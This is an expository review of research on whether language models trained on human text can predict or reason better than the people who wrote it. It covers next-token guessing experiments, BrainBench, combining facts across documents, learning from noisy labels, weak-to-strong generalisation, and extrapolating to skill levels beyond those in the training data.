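The most direct way to compare a model with a person is to have both guess the next token from the same context. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, paid 60 people to work through random passages of web text, guessing each token before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every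 participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap may arise because tokens can be pieces of words, which people aren't used to guessing. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell whether this was because the task had become more natural for people or because the filter had removed many rare names, which models know better.

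Training scores a model on the probabilities it assigns to tokens, not just on its top guess, but nobody can write out probabilities for 50,000 tokens. So in a second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people two candidates for the next token, one real and one drawn from the smallest version of GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They used the answers to estimate people's perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. A perplexity of 12 means being as uncertain as someone choosing among 12 equally likely options. People again did worse than small models. This result is less secure than the first because participants could choose from only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring hard to understand, and poor calibration raises perplexity even for someone with a good sense of what comes next.

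These models date from 2019 to 2021, when people wrote much better text than models did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that coherent writing requires only one reasonable continuation at each point, whereas a low log loss requires sensible probabilities for every possible continuation. For example, knowing how common each surname is helps a model predict who a news story will quote next but does little to improve the stories it writes. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have predicted text better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that they could still be bad at planning.

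### Predicting neuroscience results

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compares models with people on a task much closer to forecasting. Neuroscientists on the team rewrote abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 to change the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. The background and methods stayed the same, and the altered abstract still had to make sense. The test, called BrainBench, is to pick the real abstract in each of 200 pairs.

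The 171 neuroscience experts in the analysis were right 63.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised this to 66.2%. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the experts' average. The models therefore did better than other experts with the same information, but worse than the researchers who wrote the original abstracts, who would presumably have scored close to 100% because they knew what they had found.

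Luo and colleagues did not have the models generate text. They computed each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with lower perplexity as its choice. A model gets full credit even if it assigns the real abstract only 10% more probability than the altered one, although sampling between the two would then pick the real one only 52% of the time. The 81.4% is therefore closer to the accuracy of greedy decoding between two options than to the accuracy of sampled text. The result still bears directly on imitation, because several of the models were trained only on next-token prediction. These base models scored roughly two to four percentage points higher than their chat versions.

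#### Whether the models had seen the answers

A model trained on the original abstracts would assign them higher probability without predicting the findings. Luo and colleagues first looked for passages that an ordinary file-compression program can't shorten much but a model predicts easily, which suggests memorisation. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the test abstracts did not. However, scientific articles known to be in some models' training data mostly didn't show it either, so the method could miss an abstract that appeared once in a model's training data.

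Two other checks are more convincing. Models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have been online before training ended. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding preprints and all the test items, and it too beat the experts.

#### Forecasting or spotting what fits

The models used the rest of the abstract as well as the altered sentences, so they did not win only by detecting that those sentences sounded slightly wrong. Their accuracy fell sharply when Luo and colleagues showed them only the sentences containing the changes. It also fell when the researchers replaced the surrounding sentences with others from the same subfield.

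Still, the rest of an abstract can reveal more than was known before the experiment. Its authors wrote the opening sentences after they had the results, and people tend to introduce a study in a way that leads up to its findings. The human experts saw the same hints, so the comparison with them is fair, but 81.4% may overstate how well these models would predict an experiment that nobody has run yet.

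A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), supports this reading. It found that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench. Such a model reads an abstract's conclusion before its methods, so it isn't forecasting in any ordinary sense. The chain rule works in either direction, so a perfect model would give a text the same probability whether it started from the first token or the last. The test measures how well the parts of an abstract fit together. The models seem to judge this differently from people, since item difficulty had a correlation of 0.75 between models but only 0.15 between models and experts.

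### Forecasts in other fields

*Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) applies the test of choosing between real and altered abstracts to another field. Most later studies instead ask models to make predictions, and they use AI assistants whose training went beyond imitation. These studies have had more mixed results.

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) report in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* that GPT-4 forecast the effects in a large experiment on emotions and gender about as well as the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation with the actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5. This was a single study, but *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* covers 70 survey experiments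 with 469 effects. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would answer under each condition and used the difference between conditions as its prediction. These predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and their correlation with the real effects stayed high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, though they overestimated the size of the effects. Simulating survey answers suits a model trained to imitate human text, so this success may not carry over to experiments on cells or chemicals.

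*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and experts in the relevant subfields about 20%. Scores were lower than on BrainBench partly because the answers were harder to guess. Some questions had three or four options, and others required a written answer or a number within a set range. The models also saw a separate description of the experiment rather than an abstract written around its result.

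The experts' one clear advantage was that they could judge which questions they were likely to get right. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they said they were. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more accurate when the difference in perplexity between the two abstracts was larger. A model's probabilities may contain information about its reliability that its stated confidence doesn't, but the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

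*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent systems. Each was given a working program, its score and a proposed change, and had to predict the new score. Over 269 changes, the best system, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions shared about half their variance with the actual results (R² = 0.49). All five underestimated large changes in score, the opposite of GPT-4's error on social science. Nobody gave the same task to people, so it's unclear whether any of the systems would beat an experienced engineer.

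### Better prediction without better answers

Rewarding a model for factoring doesn't mean that training will produce one that can factor, and Yudkowsky said that GPT would obviously fail on primes of any significant size. If one token in a billion depends on factoring, a gain of nine nats on each of those tokens lowers the average loss by 0.000000009 nats. A network of limited size reduces its loss more by learning almost anything else. It also does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and a list of primes contains no intermediate steps for it to copy. When Bansal and colleagues let Claude Opus 5.5 reason as long as possible before predicting, its R² rose to 0.49, from 0.35 at the lowest setting, so the limit on what a model can work out in one step can matter on tasks much easier than factoring. Yudkowsky's argument removes one reason to expect models to stop at human level, but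 it doesn't establish where they will stop.

A model can also become much better at prediction without its output becoming more accurate. Yudkowsky stressed that log loss trains a model to predict human errors, which can take more knowledge than making them. Someone who can tell in advance which sums a careless student will get wrong may well be better at sums than the student. But a model that predicts such an error still writes the wrong answer when it continues the student's work.

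Suppose 90% of web pages give the right answer to a certain sum, 10% give the same wrong one, and a good enough reader can tell which kind a page is from its opening. One model can't tell the pages apart and always gives the right answer a probability of 90%, for a log loss of 0.325. Another model can tell them apart perfectly and has a loss of zero. If both continue a random selection of these pages, both are right 90% of the time, but the second model gives the wrong answer only on the pages that do so themselves. Its ability to tell the pages apart becomes useful when somebody chooses the context. Given the opening of a page that has the right answer, the second model is always right, while the first is still wrong 10% of the time.

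## Combining what different authors know, and going beyond them

Suppose one laboratory reports that a compound blocks an enzyme, and another reports that the same enzyme drives a disease. If nobody has read both papers, nobody has written that the compound might treat the disease. A model trained on both papers has the facts it needs to suggest this, but we can't tell from Proposition 1 whether it will, because the proposition only covers contexts that the process behind the training data could have produced.

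### What the loss leaves open

The log loss is computed only on contexts that occur in the data, so two models can fit the data perfectly and give completely different continuations of a context that never occurs in it.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrate this with a transformer trained on strings such as aaabbb. These strings obey two rules: they contain as many a's as b's, and no a follows a b. A prompt such as abaa breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the data, but a model could still obey the first rule by adding two b's.

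The trained network evened up the numbers for 43.7% of such prompts, averaged over 20 training runs, and an untrained network never did. The researchers trained two more networks with an extra loss term, which rewarded this behaviour in one and discouraged it in the other. All three kinds of network reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but behaved very differently on the impossible prompts. The 43.7% must therefore come from a tendency built into the architecture and the training procedure, which researchers call an inductive bias.

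Few real prompts have a probability of exactly zero, but very rare ones cause almost the same problem. Suppose a prompt begins one text in a billion, and the right answer follows it 90% of the time. If a model gives that answer a probability of only 10%, its average loss rises by less than two billionths of a nat. Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result, in a simplified setting, about learning a task from examples in the prompt. A model can match the data as closely as we like and still fail to learn the task from a long enough list of examples.

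### Questions that no single author can answer

Abreu and colleagues used their graph of invented facts to test whether a model can combine facts from different authors. This time each simulated author knew one cluster of related facts and wrote only true ones. One author might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that screenwriter received. Neither alone can answer the two-step question of which award the film's screenwriter received. Researchers call the screenwriter, who links the two facts, the bridge entity.

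Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter language model on six million paragraphs of single facts. To teach it the format, they added up to 80,000 two-step sentences, each combining two facts known to the same author. Then they asked it roughly 65,000 two-step questions that each needed facts from two different authors.

With all 80,000 examples, the model answered 34% of these questions correctly. It completed nearly all the single facts, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its errors. A model that always named the most common award, whatever the film, would be right about 20% of the time. That would still beat every author, since none of them could answer any of the questions, so only the other 14 percentage points are evidence of combining what different authors know. Phrasing the single facts in more varied ways raised accuracy to 37%, but doing the same for the two-step sentences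 made no difference.

Abreu and colleagues explain the combining by a bias towards simple solutions. A model could memorise every two-step sentence, or it could store the single facts and look up two in a row. Let N be the number of two-step sentences in training, F the number of single facts, and κ a fixed cost for chaining two lookups. If we measure complexity by the number of stored entries, memorising costs at least N and chaining at most F + κ. A learner that always chooses the simplest solution that fits the data will chain whenever

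$$N>F+\kappa$$

The graph has about 54,500 facts, so 80,000 sentences are enough unless κ exceeds 25,500. Most of the training text consists of single facts, which the model has to store anyway, so chaining requires even less additional storage. By this reasoning, the model should have answered nearly every question. Its score of 34% suggests that the number of stored entries is a poor measure of simplicity for a real network.

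### Why known facts fail to combine

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a better explanation by examining the network's internals. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented single facts and on two-step questions built from only some of those facts, then tested it on new two-step questions.

| First fact used in trained two-step questions | Second fact used in trained two-step questions | Accuracy after long training |
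|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect |
| No | Yes | Clear gains, but later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers then have to look up the second fact. Training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to look anything up, because the lower layers have already found the answer. The upper layers learn to look up only those facts that served as the second step of a training question. A specialist's fact that nobody has built on may therefore be useless as a second step, even though the model can recite it. This may partly explain the low score in Abreu and colleagues' experiment.

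Zhang, Wang and colleagues then made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the network applied the same lookup twice. This looped network generalised to all four kinds of question. The single facts in the training data were enough to answer the questions, but the standard architecture couldn't use them.

The training objective can also make it harder for a model to combine facts. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used two separate sets of 5,000 facts and gave the models two-step examples from only one. On two-step questions about the other set, neither an ordinary transformer nor a looped one ever exceeded 1.2% accuracy. They note that looped networks can succeed with many more two-step examples per fact than the study used.

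They then designed looped networks that pass the bridge entity to the second round in the same form as a word in the input. When trained to predict only the final answer of each sentence, two of the three versions reached nearly 100% accuracy and stayed there. When trained with log loss on every token, one of those two never exceeded 1%. The other peaked at 78% on average and then declined, finishing between 14% and 86% in different runs.

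One reason is that the next word after "the mother of Anna's" could be about her birthplace, her job or anything else. Ordinary training makes the network predict that word at the same position where it needs to work out who the mother is. When Zhang and Chen removed this prediction from the loss, the version that had failed reached 81% to 98% accuracy, although its accuracy later fell again. Their networks are tiny, but the unmodified loss is the one developers use for language models.

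Large networks trained on ordinary text also struggle with questions that take two steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, answering a question stated in seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that one person was born in the same year as another, and the last asked for a birth year that could be found by following one of those links. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best transformers were right about half the time, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

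#### Writing out the step

A model can avoid most of these difficulties by writing down the bridge entity. When Abreu and colleagues trained their model to name the screenwriter before the award, it answered more than 60% of the questions correctly, up from 34%. Once the screenwriter's name is in the context, the remaining question is one that some author has answered. The researchers point out that this turns the problem into selection, in which the model selects one author for the first step and the context then leads it to select another who knows the next fact.

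Still, no single author could give the complete answer, so a model can outdo its authors in this way without learning anything new to someone who had read them all. Writing out steps also requires knowing which steps to take. The question about the screenwriter's award specifies both steps, but a question about how to treat a disease does not indicate which enzyme to look up.

### Facts scattered across documents

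Sometimes no document states a fact, but many documents together imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 further on statements such as the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but no statement named it, and the cities the statements did name were all at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris. The model was trained on five such cities at once, with about 5,000 statements for each.

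When the researchers then asked which city it was, the model named the right one 56% of the time. In multiple-choice questions about typical food there, it gave the right dish a probability of 57%, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The prompts contained none of the distances, and the model did not write out any reasoning.

Training with log loss favors learning the city's location, because a single point on the map predicts thousands of distances. But a model that predicted every distance correctly and couldn't name the city would have the same loss on this data as one that could. Whether the model can name the city depends on how the network stored the location and on what it had learned about Paris in earlier training.

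In the other tasks, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write the function in Python if it was simple, such as adding 14. Models trained on flips of a biased coin consistently assigned more probability to a bias of 0.8 when that was the coin's bias than when the bias was 0.7. Telling those two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined information from many examples.

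Combining two hidden facts was much harder. When a question required applying one learned function after another, accuracy was only 6% above the baseline, even though the training data included combinations of other functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

Both models had training beyond imitation before the experiment, and every new example was relevant to a hidden fact. In a real corpus, the clues would be mixed with enormous amounts of unrelated text. Treutlein and colleagues say this could make the task harder, though they think a more varied corpus might also help. A person with the same distances and a map could find Paris in a few minutes, so the experiment shows that the models can pool information, but not that they can make superhuman inferences.

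Pooling works better if a model gives more weight to reliable documents. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites two studies in which models did this. After training on examples that agreed with some sources and contradicted others, the models absorbed more of what the reliable sources claimed. Counting how often each claim appears would not have this effect.

### Learning a rule from flawed examples

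If most questions come up only once, a model can't take a vote among different answers to the same question. To correct an author's mistake, it has to learn a rule from other examples and apply that rule instead of copying the author's answer. It can do this for some kinds of mistakes but not others.

Suppose the right answers for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 are the same numbers, but an author writes 2, 1, 2 and 5. Every answer is off by 1, yet a straight-line model fitted by least squares recovers exactly the right line, because the errors cancel out. If the author had written 2, 3, 4 and 5, each answer would again be off by 1, but the fitted line would pass through all the wrong answers. The model learns the errors in the second case because they follow a rule that a straight line can express.

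In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained a small GPT-2 on web text after replacing half of the tokens it had to predict with random ones. The replacement raised its log loss on clean text from 2.87 to 3.59 nats per token, which they call a modest increase.

A model that fit the corrupted text perfectly would give every genuine token about half its usual probability and spread the other half over the whole vocabulary. Halving a probability adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss, which is close to the measured increase of 0.72. The network had therefore learned the language almost as well as before, and had also learned that half of the tokens were noise. Sampling from it at temperature 1 would reproduce that noise, while greedy decoding would remove it.

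Peng and Jin also trained image classifiers and scored them on their most probable label. In the last column of this table, half of the training labels were wrong ones that the researchers had chosen at random. They trained for longer to keep the number of correct training examples the same.

| Images | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with half the labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 85.4% |
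| CIFAR-100 | 79.0% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 64.5% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 73.8% | 74.8% |

The labels were right 50% of the time, and three of the five classifiers were clearly more accurate than that on new images. With all of ImageNet, about 1.28 million images, the wrong labels did no measurable harm. The classifier improved slightly, which Peng and Jin attribute to the longer training. With only 100 of the classes, the classifier was less accurate than its labels. A model needs enough examples to learn the rule instead of the noise.

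More examples don't help if the errors are systematic. If everyone who wrote the sums in a model's training data forgot to carry the one, the model would learn to make the same mistake, and training on another million of their sums would only make it more likely to do so.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked how people might train models more capable than themselves. They used a small model to stand in for the people and trained a larger model on its flawed labels. The larger model was often more accurate than the small one, a result they called weak-to-strong generalisation.

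*Trust Functions* (2026) credits Charikar and colleagues with relating this improvement to how far the student fails to fit its teacher. The relation is simplest for numerical answers and squared error. Let f* be the truth, w the weak teacher and s the student, which is the closest available function to the teacher. If the truth is among the available functions, and so is every average of two of them, then

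$$\mathbb E\big[(s-f^*)^2\big]\le\mathbb E\big[(w-f^*)^2\big]-\mathbb E\big[(s-w)^2\big]$$

This follows from the geometry of right-angled triangles. The more the student disagrees with the teacher after fitting the teacher's answers as closely as it can, the more accurate it must be. In the example of the straight lines, the teacher's average squared error is 1 in both cases. When the errors cancel out, the disagreement is 1, so the student has no error. When every answer is too high by 1, the disagreement is 0, and the inequality does not guarantee any improvement.

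Weak-to-strong generalisation is therefore another case where the assumption of an exact fit fails. A student flexible enough to copy its teacher perfectly would also copy the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues trained their students on the weak labels only briefly, which gave them less opportunity to copy those mistakes.

Later work clarifies when a student model can outperform its teacher. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove that it can in a simplified setting where it sees only the teacher's yes-or-no labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a setting where both the student's earlier training data and the teacher's labels are biased. There, training on the teacher's labels does not recover the truth even with unlimited data, and mixing the two sources generally doesn't either.

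Researchers have therefore tried to use only some of the labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model determines when it needs the teacher's label, and *Trust Functions* describes how to estimate which labels to trust. These methods are needed because students of weak teachers still do worse than models trained on correct labels, as they did in 2023.

The larger model in these experiments has usually read a great deal of text before it sees the weak labels, so it may already know how to do the task and only need the labels to identify it. The experiments therefore don't show that a model can create knowledge from bad labels alone. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that its weak and strong models differed only in size, whereas future ones may differ in how they reason and plan.

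### Asking for a better author than any in the data

Suppose a chess corpus lists each player's rating in a header before the moves and includes nobody rated above 1500. Someone then gives the trained model a header with a rating of 2000. No such header occurs in the data, so the log loss doesn't determine which moves the model should predict after it.

The model might continue the trend in skill beyond the ratings in its training data. Suppose players blunder on 16% of moves at a rating of 900, 8% at 1100, 4% at 1300 and 2% at 1500, the highest rating in the data. If the rate keeps halving every 200 points, a player rated 2000 would blunder on about 0.35% of moves. A model that learned this pattern would, when given a rating of 2000, play better than anyone in its data. A model that treated every higher rating as 1500 would still blunder on 2% of moves, but it would have the same training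 loss because the data includes no players rated above 1500.

A network might learn a single scale of skill, since that is simpler than a separate style for each rating, and it might then be able to extrapolate past the end of the scale. A 1500 player is also better than a 900 player partly because they make fewer careless mistakes, and removing more of those mistakes requires no new chess knowledge. Lowering the temperature had a similar effect on the network trained on players rated up to 1000, raising its rating to about 1500.

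However, a network can avoid a trap only if it can recognise it. If every player below 1500 falls for the same trap, the error rate is 100% at every rating in that range, so the network has no trend to continue. An impossible rating may also select for something other than skill, because in a real corpus a rating far above the rest could be a typing error or a joke.

The closest tests come from Decision Transformers, which imitate recorded behaviour after receiving a target score. *Decision Transformer* (2021), which introduced them, reports a strong correlation between the scores requested and those achieved on every task. On a few Atari games such as Seaquest, the researchers could request a higher score than any in the data, and they conclude that the model sometimes extrapolates. This is evidence that a model can go beyond its data, but only on some games, and a higher score may just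 mean doing the same things for longer.

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a two-step, deterministic counterexample. The best possible total is 2 points, but the recorded episodes from the starting position earned only 1, whichever move came first. The data contains no request for 2, so the proof assumes that the model treats it as a request for 1, the nearest one in the data. The model then picks its first move at random, although joining parts of different episodes would have earned 2. A network with a different inductive bias might do better, but its training would not require it to. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) likewise notes that asking for the highest score requires examples that reached a high score from the same start.

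Zhang and colleagues never gave their chess networks the players' ratings, so their results don't test extrapolation to higher ratings, and no published chess experiment appears to do so. Researchers could easily test this by training one network on games between players rated no higher than 1500, with the ratings included, then requesting ratings of 1500 and 2000 at the same temperature and comparing the strength of play. In robotics, Song, Mittal and Jain (*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, 2026) got robots to do tasks that operators could hardly demonstrate, but only by adding software that blocked bad commands. The robots succeeded no more often than the demonstrations made with that software.

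### New skills

Extending a trend or joining two facts is different from inventing a technique that none of the authors used. Abreu and colleagues call such invention "skill discovery" and acknowledge that their framework does not cover it. Their model learned to answer two-step questions from 80,000 examples, so only the combinations of facts were new.

Zhang and colleagues also don't claim that their chess networks reason in new ways. Their theory assumes that test positions resemble training positions, and they write that extending it to composition or reasoning would mean giving up that assumption. A chess network could gain several hundred rating points in the way they describe while playing only moves that the players it learned from would have considered.
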